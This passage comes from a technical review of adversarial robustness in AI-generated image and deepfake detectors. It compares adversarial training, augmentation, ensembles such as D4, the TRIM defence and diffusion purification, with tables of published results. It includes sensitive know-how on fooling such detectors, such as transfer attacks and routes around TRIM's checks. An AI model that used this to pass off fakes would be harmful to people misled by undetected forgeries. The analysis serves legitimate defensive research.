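Keeping the classifier secret gave almost no protection. Because the backbone stays frozen, the detector and the attacker's substitute classifier use the same features and learn to separate the same two classes, so their decision boundaries are likely to be close together. An attack that pushed the backbone's features away from their original values, without a substitute classifier, succeeded only 28% to 51% of the time.

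The attacker in this comparison trained on the same images as the detector, with the same augmentation, which made the attack easier. Musso and colleagues report that attack success rates also remained high when the training data differed.

They attribute DINOv2's partial resistance to its training, which they think makes its features change more smoothly. That may be right, but the attack took only 14 steps, and a white-box attack at 8/255 that fails on 38% of images may be too weak. A longer attack, or one with an unlimited budget, would help settle the question. The comparison did not include OpenCLIP-ConvNext-Large as a backbone, so it doesn't show how UnivConv2B would fare.

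### Does meaning protect a detector?

A common explanation is that backbone features are strong because they capture the meaning of a picture, which faint noise doesn't change. This is somewhat plausible, since an attacker limited to 8/255 can't remove a sixth finger or straighten a shadow that falls the wrong way. Shahjahan and colleagues cite a detector by Sarkar and colleagues that checks perspective, straight lines and shadows, with a reported AUC of 0.97.

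However, a network that relies on evidence people can see may still be fooled. Classifiers that tell cats from dogs rely on visible differences, and small changes to an image fool them. Visible mistakes also become rarer as generators improve, and an attacker can discard any picture that contains one.

Backbone detectors may not rely much on meaning, since they gave higher fake scores to photographs that Cozzolino and colleagues had regenerated without changing their content. DE-FAKE, which uses automatic captions, relied on meaning most directly among the detectors that Abdullah and colleagues studied. It lost several times as much recall as UnivCLIP, even by the lower figures from the later reproduction.

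### Backbones that others have adversarially trained

A developer can also build a detector on a backbone that someone else has adversarially trained. RobustCLIP is a version of CLIP adversarially trained to give an image similar features before and after an attack. That training uses no labels and is unrelated to deepfakes. Mavali and colleagues put this backbone into UnivCLIP and trained only the linear classifier, on ordinary images. The detector's developer thus avoids the computation that adversarial training requires.

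One version of the backbone was trained against attacks of 2/255 and the other against attacks of 4/255. The table gives the AUC without an attack and under two attacks at 8/255. The Diverse Input attack targets several detectors at once and randomly resizes the image as it runs.

| Backbone of UnivCLIP | No attack | PGD | Diverse Input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 0.914 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
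| RobustCLIP, 2/255 | 0.883 | 0.723 | 0.605 |
| RobustCLIP, 4/255 | 0.844 | 0.765 | 0.722 |

(In their text, Mavali and colleagues give slightly higher figures for the last column, 0.689 and 0.757.) AUC on clean images fell by 0.03 to 0.07, which is small compared with the gain.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested the same design, which they call UnivFD-AF, and got much worse results. On photographs and ProGAN fakes, its accuracy fell from 80.96% without an attack to about 2% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On GenImage, it fell from 79.8% to about 8% under AutoAttack. But it withstood C&W, with an accuracy of 75% to 77%.

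The most likely explanation for the disagreement is that the two groups ran different kinds of tests. Mavali and colleagues write that they used the same attacks as in their earlier experiments, which suggests that they replayed images made against undefended detectors. Ordinary UnivCLIP's AUC in the PGD column supports this. It is 0.001, far lower than the 0.180 from the best surrogate, so those images were probably made on UnivCLIP itself. Zhang, Wang and colleagues seem to have attacked the new detector directly. If so, the borrowed backbone resists images designed to fool ordinary CLIP but not an attacker who has its weights.

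The second test also has a flaw. The two versions of RobustCLIP gave identical clean accuracy to the hundredth of a point on both datasets, although Mavali and colleagues found a five-point difference between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues may have loaded the same weights twice. A test at 2/255 or 4/255, the budgets used to train the backbone, might also show some real robustness. Mavali and colleagues describe their experiment as a preliminary demonstration, not a recommended defence.

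### Reconstruction error as a shared weakness

Reconstruction-based detectors treat a low reconstruction error as a sign of a fake. AEROBLADE measures this error using only an image generator's autoencoder, the part that compresses an image and then reconstructs it. It has no trained classifier for an attacker to target, so one might hope it would be robust.

Jiang and colleagues attacked AEROBLADE, DIRE and LaRE² on images from four generators. With white-box access and perturbations of up to 8/255, they reduced the accuracy of all three detectors to nearly 0% on every generator. Perturbations of up to 1/255 reduced AEROBLADE's accuracy to about 20%.

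They then tested attackers who knew neither the target's method nor the generator used for its training data. For every pairing of the three methods, the target's average accuracy was between 49% and 52%. Random noise of the same maximum size reduced accuracy less. On images from FLUX, for instance, DIRE was still about 85% accurate and LaRE² about 75%.

Jiang and colleagues found that the attacked detectors tended to give every image the same label, so an accuracy of 50% doesn't mean that half of the fakes got through. A detector that labels every image "real" misses all the fakes, while one that labels every image "fake" catches them all but also mislabels every attacked photograph.

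AEROBLADE always classified pure noise as real, while DIRE trained on the generator ADM always classified it as fake. An attacker trying to pass off fakes might therefore do better against AEROBLADE than against that version of DIRE, even though their average accuracies are nearly the same. Some of the failures may also have little to do with the attack, because even without an attack DIRE was much less accurate on images from unfamiliar generators.

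In *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*, Demchenko, Ricker and Fischer tested three detectors that have no trained classifier (AEROBLADE and two successors, HFI and RDD) on 300 fakes from three generators and 100 photographs. HFI subtracts the error of a blurred copy so that plain backgrounds count for less, and RDD also compares the image with a rotated copy. They attacked only the fakes, as in the realistic case of someone trying to pass them off as photographs.

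One attack moves the image's compressed version as far as possible from where it started, and another directly increases the reconstruction error. Neither uses the detector's score. At budgets of 3/255 to 4/255, the AUC of all three detectors generally fell to 0.5 or below, though RDD was slightly more robust than the other two. Increasing the error directly was more effective, but it also changed the image more by a measure of perceived difference.

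These attacks transfer because a larger error makes a fake look more like a photograph to all of the detectors. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know a detector's threshold or how it adjusts the error. The attack on a single autoencoder also worked against detectors that used other generators' autoencoders, and combining three autoencoders in one detector did not stop it.

Jiang and colleagues found the same pattern in the features themselves. In most cases, attacks made on another detector changed the reconstruction error more than random noise did, but less than white-box attacks did. They also point out that people who make fakes have an advantage, because a photograph's error can't fall below zero, while nothing comparable limits how far an attacker can raise a fake's error.

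Secrecy also helps little here, because anyone who makes a fake with an open model already has the autoencoder that reconstructs it best, which gives them something close to white-box access. Demchenko and colleagues note that attacks may work less well on images from closed generators, whose autoencoders are not public.

The full RDD detector also uses a second score, which measures how well a diffusion model can remove noise from the compressed image compared with a rotated version of it. On 100 Midjourney fakes, this score, unlike the first, was close to useless without an attack but became more informative as the attack grew stronger, because the changes pushed the images away from what the diffusion model had learned. Including it weakened the first attack considerably and the second much less. Neither attack was designed to fool the second score, so an attacker who targeted it might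 remove that benefit too.

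## Do augmentation and ensembles make a detector robust?

Augmentation helps a detector handle compression, blur and resizing, but detectors trained with it still fail almost completely against a capable attacker. Ensembles can do better against attackers who see only a detector's outputs, provided that the members rely on different evidence. Every member of D4, the best-tested ensemble, is adversarially trained, so D4 doesn't show that an ensemble can replace adversarial training.

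### Average damage and worst-case damage

With augmentation, the training program looks for weights that make the loss small on average over random changes t, such as saving the image as a JPEG of random quality:

min over θ of the average, over training examples (x, y) and random changes t, of L(θ, t(x), y)

If compression often destroys a clue, relying on that clue raises the average loss, so training with augmentation shifts the weights towards clues that survive. Adversarial training uses the maximum loss over the allowed changes to an input instead of the average loss over random changes. A harmful change that almost never comes up at random can determine the maximum but has almost no effect on the average.

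The linear detector from the earlier example, which gives a fake a score of 2.94, can withstand JPEG and blur but still fail under PGD. Suppose that after training with augmentation, it uses the same weight for all 64 values in each 8-by-8 block of a colour channel. A blur that replaces each block with its average then doesn't change the score, and JPEG at ordinary quality barely changes these averages. But the weights are no smaller than before, so an attack at 8/255 still lowers the score by 4.72.

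| Change to the fake | Score | Probability of "fake" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.94 | 95% |
| Blur within blocks | 2.94 | 95% |
| JPEG | about 2.94 | about 95% |
| Random noise, 8/255 | 2.94 ± 0.01 | 95% |
| PGD, 8/255 | −1.78 | 14.5% |
| PGD, then blur within blocks | −1.78 | 14.5% |

The last row shows a side effect. The attacker moves every value in a block the same way, so the blur doesn't remove the attack either. A detector that relies on coarse clues can be fooled by coarse changes, which survive compression.

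Training on random noise of this size would hardly alter the detector at all. The noise raises the loss on this fake by less than 0.01%, from a starting value of 0.05, while PGD raises it to 1.94. (Much heavier noise is the basis of a separate defence that comes with guarantees.)

### Results after ordinary processing

The best current detectors remain accurate after ordinary image processing. The detector in *Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) averaged 92.1% accuracy over fourteen settings of JPEG compression, resizing and blur, compared with 91.7% and 90.6% for two competitors, GAPL and DDA. The new detector stayed above 95% on images enlarged up to twice their size, but was less accurate than both competitors on images shrunk to half size or compressed below JPEG quality 80.

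Augmentation may not be the main cause of such results. *When Detectors Forget Forensics* (2026) introduces a face-swap detector and compares it with three older detectors retrained with the same augmentation. The older detectors' performance still fell sharply under severe compression and blur, while the new one was more stable, which the paper attributes to the new detector's features.

Developers have good reason to use augmentation even if nobody attacks the detector, because compression alone can make a detector miss nearly all fakes if it hasn't been suitably trained. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), a version of the NPR detector trained on ProGAN images classified 99.9% of compressed real images correctly but detected only 0.1% of compressed fakes.

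### Results under attack

CNN-F is the clearest case of a detector that withstands ordinary image damage but fails under attack. Its developers trained it with heavy JPEG and blur augmentation. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues tested it in *D4* (2024) on fakes from ProGAN, the generator used to train it. Its average precision was 100% without an attack, but an attacker who could only send it images and see its outputs fooled it every time.

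Eddoubi and colleagues attacked both CNN-F and the detector by Corvi and colleagues, a modified CNN-F trained with stronger augmentation. The white-box attack at 16/255 reduced the AUC of both from 0.99 to 0.00. When the attacker had access only to the other six detectors in the set, the AUC was 0.26 for CNN-F and 0.13 for the more heavily augmented detector. The extra augmentation didn't protect the detector from either attack, but these results don't show that it made the detector more vulnerable, because the two networks also differ in how they process fine detail.

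DDA did very well on compressed and blurred images, but it was one of the two outside detectors that failed badly on the RAID images. The two tests used different images, so the comparison is rough.

JPEG compression, which a file may undergo online, did little to protect detectors based on reconstruction error from attack. Demchenko and colleagues tested this in *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples*. Saving attacked fakes as JPEGs of quality 90 helped the detectors slightly. Stronger compression harmed the detectors more than it weakened the attack, and they generally still misjudged the attacked fakes.

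None of these studies attacks the same image detector trained with and without augmentation, so they can't isolate its effect. The closest evidence comes from Goodfellow and colleagues, who found that noise augmentation barely helped on handwritten digits, and from Alavi's speech detectors, where random filters gave almost no protection on real-world recordings. Most papers on new detectors don't include any attacks. Eddoubi and colleagues complain that researchers test detectors against resizing, blur and compression but neglect adversarial robustness.

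The missing test would be easy to run. Augmentation adds no processing when the detector is in use, so an attacker has no extra defense to work around. Ordinary white-box PGD with enough iterations is therefore a serious test.

### Training on the worst of several changes

A developer can also generate several random changes and train on the one that does the most harm. Fatima, Khan and Behzad (2025), in *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations*, did this with six families of edits:

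- shifting the JPEG grid and recompressing
- slight warping
- removing the image's noise and adding artificial grain
- smoothing the seams around a face
- small changes in colour or brightness
- re-encoding of the kind that social apps perform

For each training image, the program picks three of the six augmentations, applies them with random settings, and runs the detector on the three results. It then trains the detector on the result with the highest loss. As a separate defence at test time, the detector averages its scores over three slightly altered copies of the image.

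On 240 test images, the detector's AUC was 1.0000 without edits and under each of the six families of edits. At the chosen threshold, it made two mistakes under JPEG, two under artificial grain, and none elsewhere. The text gives accuracy under grain as 98.75%, but two errors in 240 is 99.17%. With so few images, the true error rate under either edit could be as high as 3%.

However, the test used the same six families as the training, and it included no gradient attack or attacker who adapted to the defence. The perfect AUC on unedited images suggests an easy dataset, on which a detector with ordinary training might have done just as well. Moving the threshold from the default 0.5 to 0.857 raised accuracy under artificial grain from 94.17% to 98.75%. Fatima and colleagues credit their method with this gain, but it is not evidence that the training helped.

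Strictly speaking, this method doesn't quite avoid adversarial training, because the program uses the current model's errors to choose what to train on. This is a min-max problem with a very weak attacker, which gets three random tries and no gradients. The method does avoid most of the extra computation of adversarial training. Trying three edits takes three forward passes and no backward ones, so training needs perhaps two to three times the usual computation.

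The weakness of the search matters a lot when the attacker may change every pixel. On the linear detector, the worst of three random noise patterns at 8/255 lowers the score by about 0.01 on average. The worst of a million lowers it by about 0.06, and PGD lowers it by 4.72. Three tries make more sense for a family of edits with only a few settings, because they cover a fair part of the possibilities. Alavi's worst-case filters, which protected better than random ones, also came from a small family, but the method found them with gradients.

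The word "adversarial" in a paper's title doesn't necessarily mean that its method defends against attacks, either. *Combating Pattern and Content Bias* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an "adversarial training mechanism" that trains a detector against a second network, which tries to identify an image's generator or subject from the detector's features. This is meant to help the detector generalise to new generators. It isn't a defence against attacks, because the training doesn't use images altered to fool the detector.

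### Why different networks are not enough

An ensemble combines the outputs of several detectors so that a change that fools one might not fool the rest. This often fails because detectors trained for the same task tend to rely on the same fragile clues. Two earlier defences, EnsembleDet and ARDD, each combine three different network architectures, but Hooda and colleagues found that the best query attacks fooled both 100% of the time.

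Ensembles of this kind continue to do well in tests of generalisation. *Robust Deepfake Detection* describes one that came fourth in the NTIRE 2026 Robust Deepfake Detection Challenge. It combines a network for overall texture, one for the face and one that includes CLIP. Its developers measured how similar the three sets of features were and found them complementary. Complementary features help catch unfamiliar fakes, but features that differ on ordinary images can still fail together when an attacker targets all of them.

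### How D4 splits the evidence

D4 gives each detector in its ensemble a separate part of the frequency spectrum. Hooda and colleagues noticed that the traces in generated images are spread so widely over the spectrum that a detector can work fairly well from a random 6% of the frequencies, though not from a random 6% of the pixels.

They first attack some fakes and measure how much each frequency contributes to the damage. Then they rank the frequencies and assign them in turn to the ensemble's four members, so that the fragile ones are spread evenly. Each member is a ResNet-50 that receives only its own frequencies, with the others set to zero.

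The theoretical argument counts the directions in which an attacker can move an image. Suppose a member makes a mistake once its loss rises by γ, and the attacker may move the image by a total (Euclidean) distance ε. If the loss is roughly linear with gradient g, a useful direction must have a slope of at least γ/ε. With k such directions at right angles to one another, the squared length of the gradient must be at least k(γ/ε)², so

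k ≤ ε²‖g‖² / γ²

Now take n similar members with disjoint frequencies, whose gradients are therefore at right angles. To fool all of them, a direction must raise the sum of their losses by nγ. The squared length of the summed gradient is n‖g‖², which gives

k ≤ ε² · n‖g‖² / (nγ)² = ε²‖g‖² / (nγ²)

If the attacker's budget is six times the smallest change that fools one member, up to 36 such directions can fool that member, but at most nine can fool four members together. By the same reasoning, the smallest change that fools all four is √4, or two, times as long as the smallest change that fools one. This makes the attack harder, but the change needed is still only a third of the attacker's budget.

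The argument also assumes that the attacker must split one perturbation budget among the members. If no two members saw the same pixels and the limit applied to each colour value separately, as an 8/255 limit does, the attacker could use the full limit against every member at once. The argument also compares the ensemble with one of its members rather than with an undivided detector, which might have a larger or smaller gradient.

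### D4 against query attacks

Hooda and colleagues ran six black-box attacks on diffusion-generated images of bedrooms. Each attack could use up to 50,000 queries per image, which they estimate would cost $50 to $75 on a commercial service. The Euclidean budget of 10 corresponds to an average change of about 6.6/255 per colour value if values run from 0 to 1. The table gives the lowest and highest success rates among the six attacks.

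| Detector | Average precision, no attack | Lowest success rate | Highest success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| EnsembleDet | 100% | 77% | 100% |
| ARDD | 100% | 90% | 100% |
| ARDD with other networks, adversarially trained | 100% | 18% | 97% |
| One full-spectrum detector, adversarially trained | 98% | 6% | 93% |
| D4, four members | 93% | 0% | 28% |

The last two rows are the most informative because both detectors use adversarial training and differ mainly in the split. Splitting the spectrum cut the highest attack success rate from 93% to 28% and lowered average precision by five points. Each rate comes from 100 images, so the 28% could be off by about nine points, but chance can't explain the difference. On two other diffusion models, the highest success rates against D4 were 15% and 0%.

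All four members of D4 were adversarially trained against 50-step PGD. By the earlier count, this takes 51 pairs of forward and backward passes per batch for each member, or 204 in total, so D4 doesn't reduce the computation needed for training. Hooda and colleagues include no version without adversarial training in these comparisons, so the effect of the split alone is unknown. D4 takes slightly longer to run than a single network, at 0.7 seconds per image compared with 0.6.

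The ensemble lost almost all its protection when its members had different architectures. The attack's success rate was 33% against three ResNet-50s with separate frequencies, but 99% when the members were a ResNet-50, a VGG16 and an InceptionV3. Hooda and colleagues suggest that the ranking of frequencies, which they computed on a ResNet-50, doesn't carry over to other networks. They also note that their argument works best when the members are nearly identical.

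D4's reported result on fakes from StyleGAN, an unfamiliar generator, makes it look more robust than it is. The attack succeeded against D4 14% of the time and against CNN-F 100% of the time. When Hooda and colleagues combined the two detectors and flagged an image if either classified it as fake, the attack succeeded 54% of the time. But any image that gets past both detectors has also got past D4, so the rate for D4 alone should be at least as high. Either the attack on D4 alone missed many changes that would have worked, or the 14% leaves out fakes that D4 had missed before any attack. The second explanation is quite likely, since D4's average precision on these fakes was only 67%.

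D4's resistance to these attacks didn't extend to ordinary image damage either. Mild random noise lowered its average precision from 93% to 78%, and JPEG compression lowered it to 83%.

### What happens when the attacker has D4's weights?

The 2024 paper has no white-box results and leaves defence against white-box attacks to future work. An earlier version, *Towards Adversarially Robust Deepfake Detection* (2022), does include such results. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues split the spectrum of StyleGAN faces among up to eight small networks and attacked the ensembles with 500 steps of PGD. Ensembles that also used randomness reached about 70% accuracy, while a single detector with adversarial training fell to 0%.

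The budget in that test was only 1/255, so we can infer little from it about robustness at 8/255. Randomness can also hide gradients from an attack that doesn't average over it. A white-box attack on the 2024 version should need no new technique, because the frequency transform and the four networks all have usable gradients. The attacker could raise the average loss of the four networks, as Eddoubi and colleagues did with seven detectors. Another obvious test would be a transfer attack from a frequency-split ensemble built by the attacker, but Hooda and colleagues didn't report one.

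No independent group seems to have published a re-evaluation of D4. *HARD-Xception*, by Vagadiya, Sen and Hasan, also splits face images into disjoint frequency bands, but it presents a new detector and does not test D4.

### The price of listening to every member

An ensemble is hardest to fool when it flags an image if any one member does, because an attacker must then fool every member. This rule also raises the false alarm rate. If four members each wrongly flagged 5% of real images, independently of one another, the ensemble would wrongly flag 18.5%.

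Abdullah and colleagues measured this drawback by pairing their DCT detector with others and flagging an image if either detector called it fake. The figures are averages across 16 user-made variants of Stable Diffusion, using images that had not been attacked. Precision is the share of "fake" verdicts that are correct. The last column is calculated from the other two and assumes equal numbers of real and fake images.

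| Detector | Precision | Recall | Real images flagged (approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCT alone | 84.74% | 71.32% | 12.8% |
| DCT + Gram-Net | 86.63% | 86.01% | 13.3% |
| DCT + UnivCLIP | 82.97% | 89.95% | 18.5% |
| DCT + Resynthesis | 78.00% | 87.13% | 24.6% |

With UnivCLIP added, the share of real images flagged as fake rises by almost half. Precision still falls by less than two points, partly because the pair also catches more fakes. On a platform where 1% of images are fake, the pair would catch about 19 more fakes in every 10,000 images and raise roughly 560 more false alarms. Adding Gram-Net instead is a much better trade-off here, because it raises recall by nearly 15 points with hardly any extra false alarms.

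These gains in recall are for unfamiliar generators and don't carry over to attacks. Under the content-changing attack with the CLIP-ResNet surrogate, UnivCLIP alone still caught 80.7% of fake faces, so a pair that included it would catch at least as many. DCT, the weakest detector under that attack, could add little, and an attacker who used surrogates for both detectors might lower the total.

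## Can a detector be protected at test time, without retraining?

A test-time defence leaves the detector's weights unchanged and either cleans each file before classification or checks the verdict afterwards. The best-performing one, TRIM, restores most of the accuracy lost to attacks on the undefended detector, but its developers never tested attacks aimed at the complete defence. Cleaning images with a generative model works much worse because it destroys the traces that detectors use.

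### How TRIM works

Zhang, Wang and colleagues developed TRIM after adversarial training collapsed on their detectors. They noticed that successful attacks tend to leave a detector's confidence unusually high or low. White-box attacks keep pushing the score after the classification has changed, so the detector gives the wrong answer with very high confidence. Black-box attacks often stop just past the threshold, where confidence is low.

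TRIM measures confidence by entropy. If the detector gives a probability p that an image is fake, the entropy is

H = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

This is zero when the detector is certain and about 0.69 when p is 50%. TRIM then works in two stages:

1. If the entropy lies outside a set band, TRIM reverses the verdict and stops.
2. Otherwise, it blurs, randomly crops and mirrors a copy of the image and runs the detector on that copy. If the two outputs differ too much, it reverses the first verdict.

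The measure of difference is the KL divergence. If the copy gets a probability q of being fake,

KL = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The second stage relies on an attack's effect being more fragile than the genuine evidence. Because the detector can only answer "real" or "fake", reversing a wrong answer always gives the right one.

The linear detector from the earlier example can show the steps. It gives a fake a 95% probability, which an attack at 8/255 lowers to 14.5%. For UnivCLIP, Zhang and colleagues set the entropy band at 0.000001 to 0.6 and the KL limit at 1. With those settings, the attacked image's entropy of 0.41 is inside the band, so the first stage leaves the verdict at "real". Suppose the blur and crop weaken the attack so much that the copy gets 90%. Then

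KL = 0.145 × ln(0.145/0.9) + 0.855 × ln(0.855/0.1) = 1.57

This exceeds 1, so TRIM changes "real" to "fake". If the copy's probability had been below about 80%, the fake would have passed as real. The table shows other cases, with invented probabilities for the copies.

| Fake image | Probability of "fake" | Entropy | Probability for the copy | KL | Final verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 95% | 0.20 | 93% | 0.003 | Fake |
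| 8/255, copy weakens the attack | 14.5% | 0.41 | 90% | 1.57 | Fake (reversed) |
| 8/255, attack survives in the copy | 14.5% | 0.41 | 30% | 0.07 | Real |
| Attack that leaves the detector almost certain | 0.0000001% | 0.00000002 | – | – | Fake (reversed) |
| 4/255 | 64% | 0.65 | – | – | Real (reversed) |

The last row shows that the rule can reverse a correct verdict. An attack at 4/255 is too weak to fool the undefended detector, which still puts the probability of a fake at 64%. TRIM treats that low confidence as a sign of attack and changes the verdict to real.

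With UnivCLIP's settings, TRIM reverses any verdict in which the detector is less than about 71% confident. CNN-F's upper entropy limit is only 0.1, so TRIM reverses its verdicts below about 98% confidence. This does little harm on ordinary images only because CNN-F's confidence is nearly always higher than 98%.

### Results against six attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested TRIM against PGD, C&W, AutoAttack, FAB, Square (which only queries the detector) and StealthDiffusion (which targets detectors of generated images). All except C&W had a perturbation budget of 8/255. Without TRIM, the detectors averaged between 3% and 16% under these attacks.

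| Dataset and detector | Clean, without TRIM | Clean, with TRIM | Average under six attacks | Lowest of the six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, CNN-F | 99.9% | 98.9% | 94.6% | 82.6% |
| ProGAN, UnivCLIP | 98.8% | 98.2% | 94.7% | 87.6% |
| ProGAN, FreqNet | 95.8% | 93.5% | 81.1% | 61.0% |
| ProGAN, NPR | 95.7% | 92.2% | 97.6% | 94.8% |
| GenImage, CNN-F | 95.5% | 89.6% | 86.7% | 73.2% |
| GenImage, UnivCLIP | 91.8% | 85.2% | 83.9% | 60.3% |
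| GenImage, FreqNet | 95.8% | 85.7% | 71.7% | 48.0% |
| GenImage, NPR | 95.4% | 92.0% | 93.5% | 75.9% |

Robust accuracy averages 91.97% on ProGAN and 83.96% on GenImage across the four detectors. TRIM lowers clean accuracy by 0.6 to 3.5 points on ProGAN, but by up to ten points on GenImage.

The averages make TRIM look stronger than it is, because an attacker can choose whichever attack works best. They also include attacks that failed even without TRIM. FAB, for example, didn't lower the undefended FreqNet's accuracy on ProGAN. The last column is a better guide, and in it FreqNet does worse than guessing on GenImage.

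### Why accuracy sometimes rises under attack

With TRIM, CNN-F is 98.9% accurate on clean ProGAN images and 100% accurate under PGD. When the detector and thresholds come from ProGAN but the test images come from GenImage, accuracy is 54.8% without an attack and still 100% under PGD.

TRIM reaches 100% accuracy because the attack reveals the correct label. PGD leaves the undefended detector almost certain of the wrong answer on every image, so TRIM reverses every answer, even on images that the detector would have misclassified without the attack. The 100% can't be a measure of robustness, because no competent attack raises accuracy. Attacks may also have revealed the correct labels to the face-swap detectors that Serrano and colleagues retrained.

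These results therefore show how well TRIM recognises attacks designed for an undefended detector. They include any correct verdicts that TRIM reverses, but none of the attacks was designed to cause such reversals. An attacker could cause them by making the detector slightly less confident that a fake is fake, as in the 4/255 example, or so confident that the entropy falls below the band. Either might take a smaller change than fooling the undefended detector.

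### Two adaptive tests that leave out the second stage

Zhang and colleagues also ran two attacks meant to keep the entropy inside the band: PGD with a budget of only 1/255, and a version of C&W that stops as soon as the verdict changes. The table gives accuracy under each attack, and its first column gives the average for the entropy check alone.

| Dataset and detector | Entropy check only, average | TRIM, PGD at 1/255 | TRIM, minimal C&W | TRIM, average |
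|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProGAN, CNN-F | 19.4% | 92.1% | 90.8% | 91.5% |
| ProGAN, UnivCLIP | 25.3% | 91.2% | 83.8% | 87.5% |
| ProGAN, FreqNet | 24.6% | 74.9% | 69.3% | 72.1% |
| ProGAN, NPR | 26.9% | 94.8% | 85.8% | 90.3% |
| GenImage, CNN-F | 18.2% | 73.3% | 81.1% | 77.2% |
| GenImage, UnivCLIP | 14.0% | 57.8% | 57.8% | 57.8% |
| GenImage, FreqNet | 36.8% | 74.7% | 82.9% | 78.8% |
| GenImage, NPR | 30.7% | 75.9% | 99.4% | 87.7% |

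The entropy check fails in these tests, so nearly all the protection comes from comparing the image with its altered copy. But neither attack is designed to fool that comparison. Both make small changes that barely push the image across the threshold, which are the easiest kind for a blur or crop to undo. An attack on the whole of TRIM would try to make both the image and its copies look moderately "real". UnivCLIP's entropy band leaves plenty of room for this, since it accepts any confidence from 71% to about 99.999994%.

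Randomness would be only a modest obstacle to an attacker. For CNN-F and UnivCLIP, the blur and mirroring are fixed and only the crop varies, so the attacker could average over crops. For NPR and FreqNet, the second stage has no randomness because the copy is just a mirror image. Blurring and resizing would destroy the evidence these detectors use.

The NPR results may also contain a mistake. The accuracies for PGD at 1/255 are identical to those for the ordinary C&W attack in the main results, with and without TRIM and on both datasets. Four matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the table may not report the PGD test for NPR.

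Feature squeezing, an older defence published by Xu, Evans and Qi in 2018, gives further reason for caution. It compares a model's output on an image with its output on a simplified copy, for example one with fewer colours or some blur. TRIM's second stage is closely related. When Zhang and colleagues tried feature squeezing on CNN-F with ProGAN images, accuracy was 98.0% under PGD but 0.4% under AutoAttack. They reject feature squeezing as unreliable because adaptive attacks defeat it, but they didn't test TRIM against a corresponding adaptive attack.

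### Purification can erase the evidence

Purification cleans an image before it reaches the classifier. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, introduced the best-known method, DiffPure. It adds random noise z to the image x to drown out the attack:

noisy image = √a · x + √(1 − a) · z

A diffusion model then removes the noise step by step. The number a starts at 1 and falls as the noise increases. Too little noise leaves the attack in place, and too much destroys the content.

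Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, used a common noise schedule in which 100 steps bring a down to about 0.90. With colour values scaled from −1 to 1, as is usual, the noise then has a standard deviation of about 43/255 relative to the image, over five times an attack budget of 8/255. That much noise leaves a cat recognisable but hides most of the faint traces that a deepfake detector uses, and the diffusion model has to fill in new fine detail.

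Cleaning can therefore leave a generator's traces in a photograph, and it may also remove the original generator's traces from a fake. Even a much gentler process leaves such traces in photographs. In *When Synthetic Traces Hide Real Content*, Mandelli, Bestagini and Tubaro (2024) passed about 1,000 photographs of faces through the autoencoders of four versions of Stable Diffusion, without adding noise. The copies looked almost the same as the originals, but a detector trained on real and fully synthetic faces scored the large majority as synthetic. The copies' frequency spectra resembled those of the photographs, except for peaks that Mandelli and colleagues attribute to resampling in the autoencoder.

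DiffPure's results on detectors fit this account. The table gives accuracies from Zhang and colleagues, with the average over the same six attacks.

| Detector | ProGAN, clean | ProGAN, attacked | GenImage, clean | GenImage, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-F | 53.4% | 53.9% | 66.9% | 61.0% |
| UnivCLIP | 62.5% | 61.4% | 60.7% | 57.4% |
| FreqNet | 49.8% | 51.1% | 50.6% | 51.1% |
| NPR | 53.6% | 53.5% | 50.8% | 50.6% |

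Attacks hardly lower these accuracies, so DiffPure seems to remove most of their effect. But it also removes most of the evidence detectors use to spot fakes. FreqNet and NPR, which depend on fine detail, perform at about chance.

Jiang and colleagues found the same problem with detectors that measure reconstruction error. Cleaning unattacked images reduced accuracy to 62.8% for DIRE, 51.1% for LaRE² and 53.8% for AEROBLADE. On attacked images, accuracy stayed near 50% in most settings. They had matched the purifier to the images' generator to rule out an unfamiliar model as the cause.

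One suggested explanation for why attacks on detectors that rely on reconstruction error survive purification is that reconstructing an image is so similar to purifying it. This may be part of the reason for DIRE, but it doesn't fit AEROBLADE, which uses no diffusion process. Purification also lowers the detectors' accuracy on clean images, and that is enough to explain why it fails. It makes all images easy to reconstruct, so the difference in reconstruction error between real and generated images mostly disappears.

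An early experiment on face swaps was more encouraging. Gandhi and Jain (2020), in *Adversarial Perturbations Fool Deepfake Detectors*, used Deep Image Prior, which cleans an image by fitting an untrained network to that image alone. The network tends to reproduce the main structure before the noise, so stopping early leaves out much of the noise. After this cleaning, the detector caught 95% of attacked fakes that had previously fooled it and was 98% accurate in other cases.

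The evidence may have survived because Deep Image Prior doesn't use a generator trained on other images, or because the face swaps left coarser traces than a modern generator does. However, the test used only 100 images, and the attacks targeted the detector without the cleaning step.

### What stronger tests found on ordinary classifiers

DiffPure looked much more promising for classifying objects, where fine detail matters less, but its reported robustness fell as the tests improved. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

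| Evaluation of DiffPure | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original paper, AutoAttack | 70.6% |
| Lee and Kim, PGD averaged over the randomness | 46.8% |
| *ADBM*, a similar attack | 45.8% |
| A later test with the same random numbers in attack and defence | 16.8% |

The original test saved memory by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving an equation backwards and can be inaccurate in practice. Lee and Kim instead computed gradients through a shorter denoising process with the same total noise. Under PGD attacks, accuracy was 74.4% with the adjoint gradients and 46.8% with theirs. *ADBM* (2024) reported nearly the same figure, and *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) also found DiffPure weaker than first reported when the attack used exact gradients.

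Other purifiers did worse in Lee and Kim's tests. GDMP fell from 75.6% to 24.1%, ADP from 66.9% to 33.5% and DISCO from 47.2% to zero. The higher figures came from BPDA attacks, which treat the purifier as if it returned the image unchanged. This approximation works fairly well for JPEG or a light blur, but *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that diffusion purifiers alter even clean images too much for it to hold.

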